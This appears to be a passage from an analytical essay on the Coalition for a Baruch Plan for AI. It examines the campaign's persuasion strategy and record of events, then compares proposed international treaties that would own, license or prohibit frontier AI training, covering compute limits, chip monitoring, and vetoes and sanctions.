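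By early 2026 he held nearly the opposite view. He wrote that even a perfect treaty among a hundred nations would not matter without the United States and China, and that "it is all in the hands of two men". In a progress report on its Manifund page, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI called this a "major strategic pivot from broad state engagement to targeted influencer persuasion", which it had completed since October 2025. The new campaign is called "The Deal of the Century".

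The pivot makes it unclear whose support the Coalition can claim. People who signed the April 2024 call had endorsed a process in which ordinary states would act first because summits led by the superpowers had failed. Someone could hold that view and still think it a mistake to focus entirely on one president. The ten organisations had also joined before the pivot. The Coalition counts all ten as supporters of the new strategy but does not report having asked them about the change.

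### How the persuasion is meant to work

Guerreschi defends the strategy by arguing that a technique for making AI safe is useless unless every leading laboratory has to adopt it, that only a treaty can make them do so, and that a treaty needs both superpowers. President Xi has repeatedly called for global governance of AI, so the Coalition concludes that "Trump is the bottleneck". The inference from Xi's statements is doubtful, because a government can favour global governance in general and still refuse inspectors or limits on its own laboratories. Similarly, the Soviet Union proposed to outlaw atomic weapons in 1946 while resisting the controls that Baruch wanted.

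The next step is to identify about a dozen people who could change Trump's mind. The Coalition's main document, the *Strategic Memo*, profiles more than fourteen candidates, including Vice President J. D. Vance, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the investor Peter Thiel, Pope Leo XIV, and the heads of several AI companies, among them Altman, Amodei and Musk. Each profile covers the person's interests, philosophy and predictions about AI, and suggests how to persuade them. The memo also discusses how to negotiate and enforce a treaty, and works through scenarios in which enough of these people come to agree. The Coalition published the 356-page version 2.6 on 30 December 2025.

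Guerreschi concludes from this research, which he says draws on more than 517 articles and videos, that most of the people profiled share "non-secular humanist values" and are "privately uncomfortable" with an unconstrained race to superintelligence. Such sources can show what people have said in public, and several of those on the list have spoken about the dangers of AI. The sources are much weaker evidence of what anyone thinks in private, and the strategy depends on that private unease being strong enough for someone like Vance to risk his standing with the president.

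The Coalition then tries to reach these people through acquaintances and staff, whom it calls "introducers". It has written letters tailored to each target's outlook. At the start of 2026, it aimed to get three or four targets to agree privately on a joint approach to Trump, who would then propose the treaty to Xi.

The Coalition has prepared a pitch for that last conversation. It says the treaty would be Trump's signature achievement and a case of "peace through strength". According to the pitch, the treaty would also protect American economic leadership, prevent Chinese dominance and remove a danger to his own family. Guerreschi promises him a legacy "worth 100 Nobel Peace Prizes". The Coalition also appeals to destiny, because Trump was born on 14 June 1946, the day Baruch presented his plan. One of its reports puts the presentation "within an hour of his birth", but that timing is the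 Coalition's own claim.

The coincidence gives Trump no reason to think the treaty is good, and Guerreschi doesn't claim that it does. It is meant to flatter Trump and might help get his attention. A more serious weakness is that the campaign relies on private persuasion but publishes its documents. Guerreschi has posted the memo publicly on ResearchGate, so Vance's staff can read its advice on how to persuade him. Chinese officials can also read that the campaign promotes the treaty, which China would co-lead, partly as a way to prevent Chinese dominance.

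### What took place and what did not

The Coalition and its predecessor have announced many more events than they have held. The table compares the main plans since 2024 with the Coalition's own later reports.

| Event | Planned date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-Summit, Italy | 12 June 2024 | Held; Guerreschi published his speech |
| Second Pre-Summit, Geneva and online | 24 October 2024 | Absent from later reports |
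| First Harnessing AI Risk Summit, Geneva | November 2024 | Put off to spring 2025, then absent from later reports |
| First US tour | October 2025 | Held, by the Coalition's account |
| Second tour: Washington, the Mar-a-Lago area and Rome | February 2026, then March–April | Absent from later reports |
| Symposium, Rome | 18 June 2026 (tentative) | Absent from later reports |
| Roundtable, Washington | September 2026 | Held, by the Coalition's account |

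The summit is the clearest failure. The Trustless Computing Association's *Announcing our Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit along the G7 Summit in Italy* shows that the Association's June 2024 event was meant to prepare for it. The fact sheet gives two different sets of November dates for the summit, and in the winter Guerreschi moved it to spring 2025. His 2026 appeal does not include a summit in its list of the Coalition's achievements to date.

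The Coalition advertises its US tour more than any other achievement. It reports more than 85 contacts, when it had expected 15 to 20. These included 23 officials of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whom it met in the San Francisco Bay Area, and 18 "national security establishment engagements" in Washington. It also left letters with staff at the three companies. The Coalition had earlier reported more than 26 meetings with laboratory staff, so its figures are imprecise. Both reports describe contacts with employees, advisers and people who might make introductions, but neither mentions a meeting with anyone profiled in the memo. The Coalition has not published the names of the people it met, so outsiders cannot check what they thought of the proposal.

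The Coalition said the tour gave it a route, through introducers, to two of its ten main targets. By autumn 2026 it claimed "working channels" to four of twelve, but did not define the term. Its goals for 2026 were more demanding and included more than thirty direct engagements with the influential people or their senior staff, and five to eight substantive meetings with the people themselves. The Coalition gave no figures for either in its autumn report.

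The timetable depended on a meeting between Trump and Xi that the Coalition expected in April 2026, but Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May. On 12 May the Coalition issued an open letter asking him to strike the deal, which left very little time for the coordinated private approach it had planned. The two presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes as the promised end of a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety. The dialogue is far short of a binding treaty, and the Coalition does not claim in its reports to have helped bring it about.

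The Rome symposium got as far as a draft programme, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI's *The ASI Race* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence), which the organisers last changed on 11 March. The morning sessions would have covered whether the Vatican could help to lead a global treaty, whether religious institutions should have a formal role in negotiating it, and what kind of process both Washington and Beijing would accept. The partner organisation was still "to be confirmed". The follow-up working sessions were scheduled for 4 and 5 June, two weeks before the symposium itself, presumably because the organisers had moved the main date and not the others. The Coalition's next progress report includes an analysis of a possible alliance between the Pope and Anthropic but does not mention a symposium.

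According to the Coalition, the Washington roundtable took place in September 2026. The organisers had hoped to attract junior or senior officials from the State Department, the Commerce Department or the White House science office, but the report of the event doesn't name the attendees. It says that the Coalition, "on what we learned", then replaced the roundtables with private consultations on what a US–China treaty would contain. It doesn't name the participants in those either. Officials may only be willing to talk in private, but this privacy makes the Coalition's most recent activity the hardest to assess.

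By then the organisation consisted of Guerreschi, its only full-time executive; a part-time chief operating officer; and a head of policy who was waiting for funding before starting work. It had no office. It planned to continue the consultations and finish version 3.0 of the memo, which it had first promised for 30 January 2026.

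## Ownership, licensing and prohibition of advanced AI

The Coalition now discusses the contents of a treaty in private, but it published a design in 2024, and other groups have published theirs. The designs differ most over who may do the most dangerous work. There are three basic answers:

- International ownership means that a body created by treaty runs the dangerous activity itself, and nobody else may.
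- Licensing means that companies and governments run it, but only with the body's permission and under inspection.
- Prohibition means that nobody may do it, including the body. Inspectors still have to check, but they have nothing to approve.

For AI, the dangerous activity is usually a large training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Treaty drafters measure a run by its total compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Three of the proposals below set a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, or a million billion billion steps. The table shows who would hold the main assets under each kind of control.

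| | International ownership | Licensing | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | The body runs the only one that may do dangerous work | Companies and governments keep theirs | Companies keep theirs but stop the dangerous work |
| Chips and data centres | The body owns those its laboratory uses, and could in principle own every large site | Owners keep them and admit inspectors | Owners keep them, and inspectors check what they run |
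| Weights of the most capable models | The body holds them | The developer holds them on the body's terms | Nobody makes new ones, and existing models stay with their owners |

Most designs mix these. Baruch's did, since his Authority would have run the plants that made bomb material and licensed much of the rest.

### The Coalition's three agencies

In spring 2024, the Trustless Computing Association described three agencies for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI kept all three in its design when it asked for donations the following winter.

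An AI Safety Agency would set global safety standards and enforce a ban on researching, training or deploying dangerous AI. The Association counts AI as dangerous if people might lose control of it or if irresponsible or malicious groups might severely abuse it. This definition includes no compute limit, so a company couldn't tell which of its projects would be illegal.

The Global Public Benefit AI Lab is the public-private laboratory from Guerreschi's op-ed, with the states in charge. It would aim to lead, or "co-lead", the world in AI that people can control. In the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, private laboratories join as partners, contributing staff, expertise and some of their intellectual property in return for a share of the revenue and permanent access to the Lab's core technology. They can still develop their own models and sell services "within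 some limits". The Initiative wants these terms to raise the partners' market value, because it believes the law obliges the heads of American companies to put shareholders first.

The Lab would therefore not take over any private laboratories. Partners would keep competing within safety limits that amount to a loose licence, and companies that stayed out would face only the Safety Agency's ban. The Initiative calls the Baruch Plan the "most appropriate inspiration" for the Lab, ahead of CERN, the European physics laboratory, but CERN is the closer match because it can't stop others from building accelerators. The Lab would become a monopoly only if the superpowers' programmes merged with it into "a single global AI lab", which the Initiative says it is open to.

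The budget is another problem. The 15 billion dollars Guerreschi mentioned in his op-ed is only the initial investment, and the Initiative expects the sum to grow five to ten times every year unless much more efficient AI designs appear. Even at the lower rate, it would pass 1.8 trillion dollars with the third increase, about when the Initiative expects the Lab to start paying for itself. By the winter, the Coalition was asking for "several hundred billion dollars", which is more realistic but much harder to raise from small states.

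The Initiative also leaves open whether superintelligence would stay illegal. Under its proposal, the new organisation might one day relax its safety rules, or even "intentionally unleash a Superintelligence", if that seemed best for humanity or if someone else was about to release a more dangerous one. Other states would have good reason to worry about who controlled an organisation that could exempt its own laboratory. Guerreschi's 2026 appeal has a clearer goal, a treaty that would prevent both superintelligence and global authoritarianism.

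The IT Security Agency would develop and certify secure systems for diplomatic communications, frontier AI controls and critical infrastructure, which the Trustless Computing Association takes to include social media. The Association acknowledges that it was already promoting this certification body before it turned to AI. The 1946 plan had no equivalent, but a treaty would need something similar because rival governments would have to exchange sensitive evidence about compliance over channels they both trusted.

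### Whether the 1946 plan licensed national plants

The Coalition's reliance on private partners looks closer to the 1946 plan if that plan also left dangerous work to others, as Guerreschi claimed in his op-ed. His *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva* makes the same claim and adds that the plan left all nuclear energy activities to states and their companies.

The speech text at Atomic Archive contradicts him on the most important plants, which the Authority had to manage itself. Baruch said that rigorous inspection was not enough for any uranium or thorium plant that could become dangerous. He also spoke of plants that the Authority would set up in several countries.

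Some evidence supports Guerreschi. Baruch asked for "managerial control or ownership", so a country might have owned a plant that the Authority's staff ran. One of the five violations he listed was operating a dangerous project without a licence or contrary to one, which implies that some dangerous projects could have been licensed. The speech leaves some room for argument about who would own the plants, but it is clear that the Authority would run them.

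In his July 2024 announcement, Guerreschi had described the 1946 proposal more accurately, as international control of all dangerous research, facilities and supply chains. By that description, a true equivalent for AI would end private control of the largest training runs, which the Coalition's Lab would not do.

### ControlAI's staged approach

*Cold War to Code War* (2024) is a short essay by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to keep AI under human control. ControlAI blames the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, even for the good of humanity. It prefers the method of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other with their own technical means, mainly satellites, and relied less on inspectors.

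ControlAI wants governments to start with measures that build trust, such as shared technical standards, shared code repositories and outside audits of AI systems. Once governments understood the risks in the same way and trusted each other more, they could create an international organisation to prevent the spread of dangerous AI and fund safe uses. In its essay, ControlAI says only that "we might revisit" the idea of such an organisation, so it approves of the 1946 plan as an option without calling for an AI version. The essay doesn't propose that the organisation own anything.

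Promoting safe uses is an idea from 1946, and starting small is sensible if trust is the obstacle. But SALT is an awkward model for AI, because a satellite can count missile silos without the other side's help, while an auditor needs the developer's cooperation. Shared code repositories might also spread the techniques that make AI more capable, which a non-proliferation body would want to contain. ControlAI says that giving up sovereignty in arms control is "largely symbolic", but Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to forgo a real bomb.

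Miotti, ControlAI's founder, later dropped most of the stages. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), he doesn't mention Baruch and proposes that the United States prohibit superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement against it.

### Designs that do not use Baruch's name

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) comes closest to Baruch's central idea, though it does not call itself a Baruch Plan. It proposes a single facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Member states would ban everyone else from training runs above a limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. The paper also suggests a lower threshold above which national regulators would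 require reports and audits. Companies could continue to develop narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging.

The consortium would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and try to make them provably safe. It would move on to stronger models only after it had succeeded. Its scientists would sign non-disclosure agreements, which they could go to prison for breaking, and would accept limits on similar work after they left. Member states would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals from the same month, pairs the consortium with a worldwide compute cap, so that it would not have to race against rivals.

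Baruch wanted the Atomic Development Authority's dangerous plants and stockpiles spread around the world, presumably so that no country could seize them all. Hausenloy and colleagues prefer to put the consortium at one site in a neutral country, such as Singapore. A single site makes secrets easier to keep, but whoever seized it would have everything. They also allow for a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead, though this would be somewhat less secure. They say they don't address whether a moratorium is politically feasible.

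The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted an agreement that would ban the dangerous work for everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The halt could last decades, until researchers had a years-long record of success in making AI do what people intend. Existing models could stay in use.

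Most of the draft is about verification. The United States, China and their partners would find the world's existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and move large concentrations into monitored facilities. Inspectors would have continuing physical access and check whether chips were training new models or only running existing ones. Outside the monitored sites, nobody could hold more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s (an Nvidia AI chip), which cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. The coalition would also restrict research that would bring superintelligence closer or weaken the monitoring. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on a treaty of this kind, cites the bans on chemical and biological weapons as precedents but warns against taking them as proof that the proposal is normal.

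AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach. The United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and they all then advance slowly together, so superintelligence arrives only in 2040. All AI research becomes public, which lets governments see what everyone is doing and enforce limits. The powers also enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", a name that implies each could destroy the other's AI hardware. The AI Futures Project recommends this course but does not expect it to happen.

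Plan A is closest to licensing, since companies keep doing the work under rules that governments enforce. One of the main risks it identifies is that a tiny group could end up controlling the world's only superintelligences. The same concern would apply to an exclusive consortium, however many countries joined it.

The three designs also differ on research. Hausenloy and colleagues would keep the most advanced research secret inside the consortium, Scher and colleagues would stop much of it, and AI 2040 proposes publishing all of it. Baruch's plan was close to the consortium design, because it allowed only his Authority to do research on atomic explosives.

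### One training run under each kind of control

A training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by a company in a member state would be five times the limit of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used about this much compute to train gpt-oss-120B, which it released for anyone to download in 2025.

Under international ownership, the training run is illegal because the company is doing it instead of the consortium, so nobody has to decide whether the model would be dangerous. The company could offer its idea and researchers to the consortium, which would decide whether to go ahead and would own any resulting weights. If the company rents chips from a cloud provider, Hausenloy and colleagues would have the provider block the run, since cloud providers already track the size of their customers' jobs. But some of the biggest AI developers own their data centres, so they would be policing themselves.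 The consortium's members would then need controls that Hausenloy and colleagues reserve for the long term, such as a register of chips.

Under licensing, a company applies for permission to train a model. A treaty could borrow the conditions that *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets for training runs between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP: information security, risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits. If the company gets a licence, it trains the model while inspectors watch, and they may stop the run. The company keeps the weights and sells the product.

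This leaves the regulator to make the hardest judgement, whether an untrained model will be dangerous. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report similarly concluded that nuclear inspectors would have to know as much about the work as the people doing it, and doubted that anyone so qualified would want the job. It cited an estimate that guarding one nationally run uranium-enrichment plant against diversion would take 300 inspectors, and called the inspectors' motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". A licensing body for AI would compete for staff with the companies it inspected.

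Under prohibition, neither the company nor anyone else can do the run. Under the MIRI draft, the company could apply to train a smaller model, of up to 10²⁴ FLOP, with methods from an approved list. Its chips would be in a monitored facility, where inspectors should notice a forbidden run. The company's best way around the limit would be to find a more efficient training method. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in about a year and a half, a run within the limit would produce a model as capable as the one the company originally planned. This is why their draft restricts research as well as chips.

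Ownership, licensing and prohibition all require inspectors to monitor large data centres. Ownership removes disputes over which training runs are safe enough, but inspectors would still have to find illegal ones. A government could also ignore the rules or protect a company that broke them, and the outcome would then depend on sanctions.

### How far chips resemble uranium

All these schemes need something scarce to control. In 1946 it was uranium. Barnard and colleagues wrote that the problem had "definable boundaries" because no other natural substance could sustain a chain reaction. They said protection would have been vastly more difficult if atomic energy could be obtained from clay or iron, and they were sure that further discoveries wouldn't change this. They also saw no prospect of reproducing on earth the fusion reactions that power the sun, but the United States tested a hydrogen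 bomb in 1952. That bomb needed a fission bomb to set it off, so uranium remained indispensable.

Advanced chips are scarce too. Miotti points out in a 2026 article that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and that Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. In one respect, this makes chips easier to control than uranium, which countries can mine on their own territory.

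Chips, however, are scarce for industrial rather than physical reasons. Other countries can build factories, and a dangerous model requires fewer and fewer chips. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023, and Scher and colleagues proposed the same limit two years later. If efficiency improved threefold each year, a training run of that size in 2025 was equivalent to about nine in 2023. Hausenloy and colleagues expected this and wanted to lower the threshold over time.

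Large data centres are easy to find. Miotti writes that they use as much power as small cities, and that the Federation of American Scientists mapped the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from freely available satellite images. It is harder to tell how they are being used, since the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

Atomic energy also had this dual-use problem, which critics often cite as a reason why AI is unlike the bomb. Barnard and colleagues found that peaceful and military work were for much of their course "interchangeable and interdependent", which was part of their case against relying on inspection. They wanted the Authority to run the dangerous plants so that any plant in other hands would be suspicious in itself. The consortium of 2023 would own its laboratory but leave other large data centres with their private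 owners, so an inspector who found one would still have to work out what it was doing.

The MIRI draft comes closer to Baruch here, though it creates no international owner. It bars anyone from keeping more than sixteen H100s outside a monitored site, so a larger hidden cluster is a violation whatever its purpose. A cluster within the limit could still do some runs that are supposed to need approval. In training, an H100 sustains very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen of them would reach 10²² FLOP, where the approval requirement begins, in about a week. They would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins.

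Private ownership makes Baruch's solution, ownership by an international Authority, more expensive. In 1946 the US government owned the American atomic plants and could offer them to an Authority. Today a government would have to buy or seize laboratories, data centres and weights from companies with shareholders, or persuade the companies to join, as the Coalition hopes to do. Private ownership helps in other ways, because governments routinely regulate companies but find it much harder to bind themselves. Barnard and colleagues attributed the failure of inspection mainly to rivalry between nations, and applied the same argument to plants run by private organisations under government control. That argument applies to AI laboratories if governments treat them as national assets, which Guerreschi thinks they already do.

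The analogy between AI and nuclear weapons is weakest on copying. A stolen bomb is a single weapon, but someone who copies a model's weights can run the model on as many chips as they can get. The owner still has the original, and inspectors can't recall the copy. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments must act before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards they would also have to control its use. Baruch, by contrast, could plan to dispose of bombs that already existed.

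Scientific knowledge spreads easily, as it did in 1946, when Barnard and colleagues noted that the basic science of the bomb was already known worldwide. This was one reason to control materials instead of secrets. Defenders of compute monitoring reason similarly about AI. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that algorithms and data vary, but all AI needs computing power, which is physical, detectable and a fair guide to how capable a model will be.

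The campaigners are less consistent on this point. *Towards an Open Transnational Constitutional Convention for AI and Digital Communications* (2023), on Guerreschi's website, concedes that countries such as Russia, Japan or Israel, and even large private groups, could build dangerous AI within a few years from open-source science, "with or without access" to American or Chinese supply chains. If so, monitoring chips would miss some of the most worrying projects, and early members such as Taiwan and the Netherlands would get less leverage from their place in the supply chain than Guerreschi hopes. The Association reasonably concludes that a ban would need very wide compliance, but this also makes the treaty harder to achieve.

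Defenders of monitoring agree that it won't work for ever. Miotti argues for acting now because he thinks the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor within a few years. Lowering the limit would help for a while, but if the compute needed fell threefold each year, the limit would have to fall a thousandfold in a little over six years. The ban would then start at 10²¹ FLOP, the level at which Miotti's 2023 treaty only began to regulate. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

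Their answer is the restriction on research, which is the most controversial part of their draft and which the rest depends on. They think it could be enforceable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to monitor those people. Baruch would have restricted research too, but explosives research needed material that his Authority would control, whereas an AI researcher can pass on a better training method in a few pages of text.

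## Sanctions and the waiver of the veto

Any plan to own, license or prohibit advanced AI has to deal with governments that break the rules. Baruch did so by adding sanctions for listed violations and a waiver of the veto to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The people who have revived his name adopt neither in their published proposals. They promise enforcement without naming penalties. They object mostly to vetoes that keep states from agreeing on a treaty, whereas Baruch wanted to stop a state that had already signed one from blocking its own punishment.

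### What the proposals specify

A system of sanctions must specify which acts are violations, what the penalties are, who decides that a violation has occurred, who enforces the penalties, and whether any state can block the decision. Even Baruch's speech did not settle all of this. He listed violations and ruled out a veto, but he left the penalties to the treaty, named nobody to enforce them, and only implied that the Security Council would decide when a violation had occurred.

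Guerreschi and his organisations wrote most of the texts that invoke the plan for AI. One is the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"*, a spring 2024 response to a call for designs of global AI institutions. The table compares these texts and ControlAI's essay with Baruch's speech.

| Proposal | Violations | Penalties | Who decides | Who carries them out | Can a state block it? |
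|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch, 1946 | Five listed offences | Left to the treaty | The Security Council, by implication | Not stated | No permanent member can |
| Trustless Computing Association, spring 2024 | "dangerous AI" | None named | Not stated | An AI Safety Agency would "enforce a ban" | Not stated |
| Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, spring 2024 | Exceeding the risk allowed by a definition of "safe AGI" | None named | The new organisation sets the definition | Not stated | Not stated |
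| Guerreschi, July 2024 | None named | None named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| ControlAI, August 2024 | None named | None named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, winter 2024–25 | Breach of "global safety standards" | None named | Not stated | The Safety Agency would "enforce" the standards | Not stated |
| Guerreschi, January 2025 | Breach of "extremely strict bans" | None named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
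| Guerreschi, early 2026 | Superintelligence and "grave misuse" | None named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The Initiative came closest to defining a violation. Its new organisation would publish and regularly update a measurable definition of "safe AGI", including the level of catastrophic risk it would accept. Governments could at least compare a project with that definition. The Association proposed that its Agency enforce a ban, but did not say what the Agency could do if a government refused to obey.

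In a progress report, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI says that thirteen pages of its *Strategic Memo* cover enforcement mechanisms "designed to prevent both ASI and authoritarianism". The two aims belong together because a body strong enough to stop a superpower could also abuse its strength. The progress report doesn't list the mechanisms or mention the veto, and in his short appeals Guerreschi asks people to support a treaty without explaining how it would be enforced.

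ControlAI explains that the 1946 plan's removal of the veto on atomic matters would have let the UN "swiftly and effectively punish violations", but it does not propose sanctions for AI. It proposes audits and other ways to check compliance, modelled on the SALT agreements, which had no penalties. A side that caught the other cheating could protest, or leave the agreement and resume the race.

PauseAI told its volunteers that the Coalition was adapting the 1946 principles "to prevent vetoes and geopolitical tensions", without saying which vetoes it meant. Guerreschi's account of the 1946 plan helps explain this vagueness.

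### Guerreschi's reading of the waiver

At the June 2024 Pre-Summit, Guerreschi said the governance of the Atomic Development Authority would "mirror that of the UN Security Council". It would have eleven member states, the five permanent members and six elected by the General Assembly, and no state would have a veto.

Baruch did not describe such a board in his speech. He left the Authority's powers and limits to a charter, and said only that its people should be competent and, as far as possible, international. The Security Council had eleven members in 1946, so Guerreschi may have taken the number from there.

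The error places the waiver in the Authority's votes on its own business, where even Gromyko accepted majority decisions, instead of in the Security Council's votes on punishment. An AI organisation that followed Guerreschi's description could therefore make all its decisions by majority and still be unable to punish the United States or China.

Guerreschi proposes working outside the Security Council at first, because he thinks it has lost much of its authority since 1946. This would free the new organisation from the Council's veto, but it would also lose the Council's main advantage, which is that the Charter obliges every UN member to carry out the Council's sanctions. A treaty organisation can bind only the states that join.

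The Initiative's executive summary, on the same page as its fact sheet, contains a similar confusion. Under the heading "AI Superpowers' Veto?", the Trustless Computing Association explains why smaller states would have good reasons to start without the United States and China. Here "veto" means a great power's refusal to join, which no voting rule can prevent.

His voting rules could also bring the veto back. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative was ready to give AI superpowers "substantial more voting weight" in the constituent assembly and in the organisation it created. If important decisions needed a two-thirds majority, any member with more than a third of the votes could block them. The United States can similarly block the International Monetary Fund's biggest decisions, because they require 85 per cent of the votes and it holds about 16 per cent. The Initiative gave no figures, so it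 is unclear whether its superpowers would have a blocking share.

Guerreschi also says that the veto defeated the plan. The Soviet Union did oppose the waiver, but according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information, the official reason for the Soviet abstention in December 1946 was that the plan didn't prohibit the bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), by the historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, calls the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. It points to growing mistrust since early 1945 and conflicting interests around the world, and says that by mid-1946 the US administration had given up whatever hope it had.

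The voting history also contradicts him. The General Assembly, where nobody has a veto, approved the plan's principles in November 1948, and the Soviet Union went on building its bomb. It would probably have done so even without the June veto in the Council. The veto stopped the Council from endorsing the plan, but an endorsement could not have made the Soviet Union sign a treaty.

### Whether the plan amounted to world government

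The historian Joseph Baratta asked in the title of an article, "Was the Baruch Plan a Proposal of World Government?" Guerreschi argues in *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva* that it was, because the plan's Authority would have had a "virtual global 'monopoly on violence'", which he considers the essence of any state, and a monopoly on the main future source of energy. He concedes that it would have lacked checks and balances and an elected parliament, and that a few states would have had outsized voting weight.

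The Authority would have had a monopoly on atomic explosives, which is much less than a monopoly on violence. Countries would have kept their armies, navies and air forces, and in 1946 the Soviet army was the largest force in Europe. Baruch did not ask for an international army or police. The first of his numbered measures, in the text at Atomic Archive, also calls for "as little interference as may be" with countries' economic plans and their existing private, corporate and state relationships, which is less authority than a government normally claims.

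Other passages in the speech support Guerreschi. Baruch told the delegates that peoples "do not belong to the governments", and he dismissed "narrow sovereignty" as a new name for isolation. He suggested punishing individuals, as governments do under their own laws, as well as states. He also hoped that success with the bomb would lead to control of other weapons, saying that a man who learns to say "A" can learn the rest of the alphabet. Guerreschi presents this hope as part of the plan, writing that the Authority's control "would eventually extend" to biological and chemical weapons.

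The plan was therefore closer to a government for one technology, and even that depended on sanctions that Baruch never specified. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Debate on World Government or Discussion of Atomic Energy Control* (1946), both supporters and opponents of world government backed the Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch proposals. The opponents are unlikely to have done so if they had understood the plan as Guerreschi does.

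Guerreschi's reading matters for AI because he wants to create what he thinks Baruch proposed. The Initiative hoped that its organisation might become a "beneficial, federal, democratic and resilient singleton". "Singleton" is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A government might consider a waiver for a few listed offences and still refuse to help create a singleton. In his 2026 appeal, Guerreschi acknowledges that many people would "understandably" rather gamble on superintelligence than accept a treaty that led to an authoritarian dystopia. Baruch's narrow waiver would be a better precedent for reassuring them than the world government Guerreschi describes.

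### The case for a waiver

The argument for a veto waiver does not depend on any theory of world government. In Baruch's version, adapted to cover any dangerous technology, it runs as follows:

1. A ban on a dangerous technology needs penalties, because no country will give up a decisive advantage in return for a promise.
2. The penalties have to come quickly, because a violator may soon become too strong to punish.
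3. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can penalise a state only if no permanent member blocks it.
4. The states most able to break the ban are permanent members or their close partners.
5. With the veto in place, the treaty would exempt the states it most needs to restrain, and the other countries would have no reason to accept that.
6. The permanent members must therefore give up the veto over penalties for breaking this treaty.

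Baruch supported the first premise by saying that "simple renunciation" of weapons had failed before when nothing backed it up. The third premise is still true. The fourth applies to AI at least as well as it did to atomic energy, since the United States and China lead in AI and both are permanent members of the Security Council.

The second premise may be stronger for AI than for the bomb. Baruch expected up to a year's warning and presumed that nobody would start a war with only one bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, while the strategic value of AI has "no obvious plateau". If they are right, a violator with a lead in AI could keep extending it, which would give other governments more reason to act early and the violator more reason to hurry.

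The argument is weakest at steps 5 and 6. A treaty could avoid the Council altogether by setting penalties that its members apply themselves, with a voting rule that lets no member protect a violator. The World Trade Organization has such a rule for trade disputes, under which a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, rejects it. The rule worked until 2019, by which time the United States, which had no veto over rulings, had blocked so many appointments to the appeals body that it could no longer hear cases. A government that loses can now stall a case by appealing.

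The argument also assumes that the other powers would carry out the penalties once nobody could block them.

### The objection that punishment means war

In 1946, critics of the waiver, including Acheson, objected that punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rule. Other countries could fight without the Council's permission if they were willing, and winning a vote would not make them willing. The waiver would therefore add nothing to the treaty's strength, while giving the Soviet Union another reason to refuse it. According to OSTI, American officials disagreed about the veto but considered no concessions on the Authority or on the staged transition.

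An obvious reply is that penalties can be milder than war. eva b, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, proposes an agreement with penalties that rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, then full economic isolation. The agreement would also restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with countries outside it, and eva b cites the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons as precedents. Customs officers and bank regulators could carry out all these steps. The proposal is meant to press states to join a verification system such as the one MIRI has drafted, but the same steps could be used against a member that cheated.

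Economic penalties are slow. An embargo stops a country from buying more chips but leaves it with those it already has. The United States and China can also retaliate, so punishing either would badly hurt the countries that did it. The second premise in the case for a waiver was that punishment must come quickly, but the penalties least likely to cause a war are the slowest.

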